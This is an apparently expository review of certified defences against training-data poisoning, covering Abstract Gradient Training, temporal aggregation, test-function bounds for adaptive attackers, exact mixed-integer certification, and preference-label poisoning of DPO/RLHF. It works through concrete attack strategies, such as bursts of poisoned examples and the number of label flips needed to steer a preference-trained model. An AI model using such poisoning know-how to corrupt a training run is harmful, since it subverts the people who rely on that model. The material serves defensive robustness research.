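A defence that has survived every attack tried so far may still fail against a new one. Worker momentum, for example, resists a fixed set of corrupted workers but fails when the set changes. A robustness certificate is a proven upper bound on the damage that any attacker in a stated class can do, even with an attack nobody has thought of yet.

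For poisoning, a certificate usually has the form

$$M(\tilde D)\text{ has property }P\quad\text{for every }\tilde D\in\mathcal{T}(D).$$

D is the clean dataset, M is the training procedure, and 𝒯(D) contains every dataset the attacker could turn D into, for instance by changing up to n examples. P might be the condition that the model still rejects a particular loan applicant.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) computes such certificates for neural networks by tracking a range of possible values for each parameter through training. After each update, the ranges must contain every model the attacker could have produced. If no model within the final ranges would accept the applicant, the certificate holds. The ranges also contain many models that no attack can produce, so a failed certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists.

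### Attackers who watch the training

Most certificates assume an attacker who alters the dataset once, before training, but they can still hold for one who watches training and reacts to the model. Suppose the learner uses each example once, in a fixed order and without any randomness. The attacker's changes then still produce a single altered dataset. If the attacker changed at most n examples, that dataset belongs to 𝒯(D), so the proof already covers it.

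The guarantee can fail if the learner goes through the data several times, because the attacker may alter the same example differently in each pass. It can also fail if the learner influences its own data, as a recommender does, because there is no fixed clean dataset.

Guarantees that average over random noise can also fail against an adaptive attacker, who can react to the noise actually drawn. AIhub's *generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020) describes certificates of this kind, which rely on random noise added to the training set. Suppose each altered dataset changes the prediction for only 1% of random draws. An attacker who knows the draw and can choose among 1,000 altered datasets will almost always find one that works, if each dataset's success is independent of the others'.

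*Abstract Gradient Training* covers repeated passes over the training data, because each step allows any permitted change to the current batch regardless of earlier changes. This also makes the bound loose, since a total budget of 50 examples is treated as up to 50 altered examples in every batch.

### Limiting the attack's duration

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) limits when the attacker can act instead of how much data it can change. The budget is either the attack's earliness, which is how long before the end of data collection the attack began, or its duration, which is the time from the first altered example to the last. Within that time, the attacker may add or remove any number of examples but cannot forge their dates.

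The temporal aggregation defence trains a new model in each period on the data from the last n periods. The k latest models then vote on each prediction. An attack that lasts τ periods can affect at most τ + n − 1 of the models.

Suppose 24 models, each trained on a different month of data, vote 17 to 7 to classify a headline as travel instead of politics. An attacker who corrupts four months of data can change at most four votes, so travel still wins by at least 13 to 11. If each model used six months of data, corrupting one month could change six votes and reverse the result.

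Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017. A model trained on the latest month sorted headlines into 41 categories with 54.1% accuracy. With 24 monthly models, clean accuracy fell little, and a sizeable share of predictions was provably safe from attacks that began up to 8–11 months earlier or lasted up to 6–9 months.

Bose and colleagues call this the closest earlier work, but note that its attacker alters the data in one shot. The guarantee would also cover an attacker who watched the monthly models and stopped before the window ended, because it holds for every possible change within the window. It does not cover a spammer who stays active all year, no matter how few false votes they cast.

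### A bound for attackers who never stop

Bose and colleagues' attacker poisons each example with probability ε throughout training. The next model depends only on the current parameters θ and the example z, so the attacker can base its choices on θ alone.

Let ℓ(θ) be the damage done by a model with parameters θ. The attacker wants the highest long-run average of ℓ. Computing this maximum exactly is usually too hard, but an upper bound needs only four steps:

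1. Choose any function λ(θ), called a test function.
2. For each model θ and each example z the attacker may send, compute the average of ℓ(θ) + λ(θ′) − λ(θ), where θ′ is the next model. Let B be the highest of these values.
3. Add up the T steps of training. Each λ(θ′) cancels against the λ(θ) of the next step, so only the first and last values of λ remain. The total expected damage is at most TB plus this remainder.
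4. Divide by T. If λ stays bounded on average, the remainder vanishes as T grows.

The long-run average damage is therefore at most

$$B=\sup_{\theta,\,z}\Bigl(\ell(\theta)+\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')\mid\theta,z]-\lambda(\theta)\Bigr).$$

The argument holds for every way of choosing z, so it covers adaptive attackers without having to model their strategy.

Bose and colleagues derive the same bound from weak duality. They write the attacker's problem as a linear program in which the attacker picks a long-run distribution of models and examples, subject to the constraint that one more update must leave the distribution of models unchanged. The test function sets the penalty for violating this constraint at each θ. A real attack never violates the constraint and so incurs no penalty, which means that replacing the constraint with the penalty cannot lower the maximum. Under an additional condition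 called strong duality, the best test function gives the exact worst case.

#### Estimating an average

Take the learner that tracks an average with θ′ = 0.9θ + 0.1z. Let the clean examples have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, let ε be 5%, and let the attacker send any number between −10 and 10. The damage is the squared error, θ².

Use the quadratic test function λ(θ) = 7.3θ². If θ is positive, the worst example is 10, and the expression in step 2 becomes

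$$\theta^2+7.3\,(0.81\,\theta^2+0.09\,\theta+0.0595)-7.3\,\theta^2=-0.387\,\theta^2+0.657\,\theta+0.434.$$

Its maximum is 0.71, at θ ≈ 0.85. By symmetry, the same holds for negative θ. So no attacker in this class can push the average squared error above 0.71, compared with 0.053 without an attack. Using 10θ² as the test function gives a valid but looser bound of 0.82.

An attacker who sends 10 every time, without looking at the model, causes an average squared error of 0.55. The best attack sends 10 when θ is positive and −10 when θ is negative. Its average squared error must lie between 0.55 and 0.71, so feedback adds at most 0.16.

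### Tuning a learner with its certificate

An operator can compute the certificate for different settings and choose the setting with the lowest value of

$$\text{clean loss}+\kappa\cdot\text{certificate},$$

where κ sets the importance of robustness. Since the operator rarely knows the data in advance, Bose and colleagues average this sum over related tasks for which they have data.

In the one-parameter example, the learning rate has a large effect:

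| Learning rate | Clean loss | Always sending 10 | Certificate | Steps to follow 90% of a real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 2.15 | 2.51 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.279 | 0.304 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.253 | 0.256 | 2,302 |

A lower learning rate reduces both the clean loss and the certificate, so the tuning rule would always select the slowest learner. But this learner also reacts slowly to real changes, which a long-run average on unchanging data does not measure. Even the slowest learner cannot get below 0.25, because the attacker shifts the average input by 0.5.

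Regularisation, which pulls θ towards zero, has a more obvious drawback. If it shrinks every estimate by a fifth, the attacker's shift falls from 0.5 to 0.4. But if the true average is 2, the learner estimates 1.6 even without an attack. Regularisation therefore helps only if the right answer is probably close to zero.

The third setting is random noise added to each update. In this example, noise with a variance of 1 raises the clean loss from 0.053 to 0.105 and the certificate from 0.71 to 0.79. In the general formula for estimating an average, too, noise appears only in a term that can't be negative, so the lowest certificate always comes with no noise. (The published formula also has a sign error that would leave no valid quadratic test function, and its clean loss leaves out the natural variation of the data.)

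### The experiments and the gap

The first experiment nevertheless used noise as its only defence. The learner estimated averages in 20 dimensions. Bose and colleagues tuned the noise on 10 random distributions, tested it on 50 others, and report that it significantly outperformed a learner without noise. By their formulas, tuning should have reduced the noise to zero, leaving the learner undefended. The formulas therefore don't explain the improvement, which may come from a difference between them and the code.

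The other experiments used linear classifiers, and the settings to tune were the learning rate and regularisation. Each classifier sorted pictures from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10 into two classes, using 30 features derived from a pretrained image model. The researchers tuned the settings for each pair of classes on other pairs. For example, they tuned the settings for the digits 1 and 7 on pairs such as 4 and 9. They computed certificates for ε from 1% to 5%.

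They also trained a reward model to score a chatbot's answers, using HelpSteer, a public collection of rated answers. This model was also linear and used features from the language model BERT. The tests covered ratings for helpfulness and correctness.

The certificates limit the hinge loss, which is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so a certificate of 0.3 would mean a long-run error rate of at most 30%. A certificate above 1 gives no guarantee about accuracy. Certificates are also looser for classifiers than for averages. An example changes a classifier only if its margin is small, and this yes-or-no condition is hard to optimise over, so the calculation allows fractional answers, which loosens the limit.

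Bose and colleagues tested how tight the bounds were by attacking the image classifiers with FGSM, PGD and flipped labels. The loss from the strongest attack was always below the certificate. They plot the gap but don't give numbers for it. In the one-parameter example, the certificate is 30% above the damage from always sending 10 when the learning rate is 0.1, and 9% above it when the learning rate is 0.01.

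A gap between the certificate and the measured damage can mean that the certificate is loose or that the attacks are weak. The gradient attacks here appear to be greedy, since they increase the current loss without planning ahead. In Zhang and colleagues' control experiments, greedy attackers often did much less damage than planners, so the best attack could come closer to the certificate than the plotted attacks do.

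The benefit of tuning is also hard to judge because the "no defense" settings in the published version are arbitrary. Comparing the tuned settings with those that have the lowest clean loss would show how much robustness the certificate adds and how much it reduces accuracy.

### When the attacker chooses the rounds

In this model, as under malicious noise, the attacker doesn't choose which examples it controls. Seeing the clean example first wouldn't help the attacker, because that example is either discarded or outside the attacker's control.

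The guarantee depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose the attacker in the one-parameter example can choose which 50 of the 1,000 examples to replace. If it sends the value 10 fifty times in a row, which requires no feedback, θ rises to 9.9 and then slowly returns to zero. The average squared error over the 1,000 steps is about 4.1, almost six times the certificate of 0.71, although the share of poisoned examples is still 5%.

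A certificate for such an attacker has to bound attacked and unattacked rounds separately. With the test function 10θ², the expression in step 2 is at most

$$-0.9\,\theta^2+0.1\le 0.1$$

in a round without an attack, and at most

$$-0.9\,\theta^2+18\,|\theta|+10\le 100$$

in a round with one. If θ starts at zero, K attacks in T rounds therefore cause a total expected damage of at most 0.1(T−K) + 100K. For 50 attacks in 1,000 rounds, the average is 5.1 per round. With 5,000 attacks in 100,000 rounds, one long block reaches about 5.0, so the bound is nearly exact.

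The bound covers any attacker that chooses which rounds to corrupt using only what it has already seen. Covering a strong adaptive attacker, which inspects each example before deciding whether to corrupt it, would require a stricter calculation because the uncorrupted examples would no longer be a fair sample.

Bounds for larger systems would be harder to compute. If the attacker can choose among channels, the calculation has to find the worst corruption pattern for every possible model. If the server keeps a momentum or reputation value for each worker, these values become part of the state, because the attacker can exploit them. The test function must also depend on the remaining budget if the bound is to reflect that an attacker with little budget left can do less harm.

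A valid bound on the long-run average still allows short periods of serious damage. With a certificate of 0.71, the squared error could exceed 7.1 up to 10% of the time.

### Neural networks and preference data

Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work. The main difficulty is finding a test function that gives a useful bound for every possible setting of millions of parameters. They suggest that AI might find one, since it has already found similar functions for proving that physical systems are stable.

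In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) write the whole training run and the final test as one optimisation problem, in which the attacker may alter at most n examples of its choice. Solving it gives both the worst possible attack and an exact certificate. The formulation enforces a hard total budget, which the step-by-step ranges of *Abstract Gradient Training* do not.

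They say their setting includes attackers who adapt during training. This is true if the attacker alters each example once, but the formulation uses the same altered example in every pass. It also assumes a fixed data order and starting point. Their experiments used only linear models with at most 320 training examples. With 100 examples, the solver could prove the worst case within an hour for at most five flipped labels. It still produced valid but looser bounds for larger budgets, while earlier methods guaranteed only 0% accuracy in all these tests.

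For preference training, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove how many labels an attacker must flip to make direct preference optimisation produce a chosen target model. They consider log-linear models, which score each answer by a weighted sum of its features. Flipping a label then changes the gradient by a fixed vector of length at most 2β, where β is a setting of the training method. Let g be the gradient of the clean loss at the target model. To make the target the new optimum, the flips must cancel g, so the attacker needs at least

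$$\frac{\|g\|}{2\beta}$$

of them. With ‖g‖ = 30 and β = 0.1, that means at least 150 flips.

This limit also holds if the attacker picks its label flips one by one after watching earlier training runs, because the final model depends only on the final labels. But it applies only to attacks aimed at that one target model. An attacker who would accept any of several harmful models might need far fewer flips.
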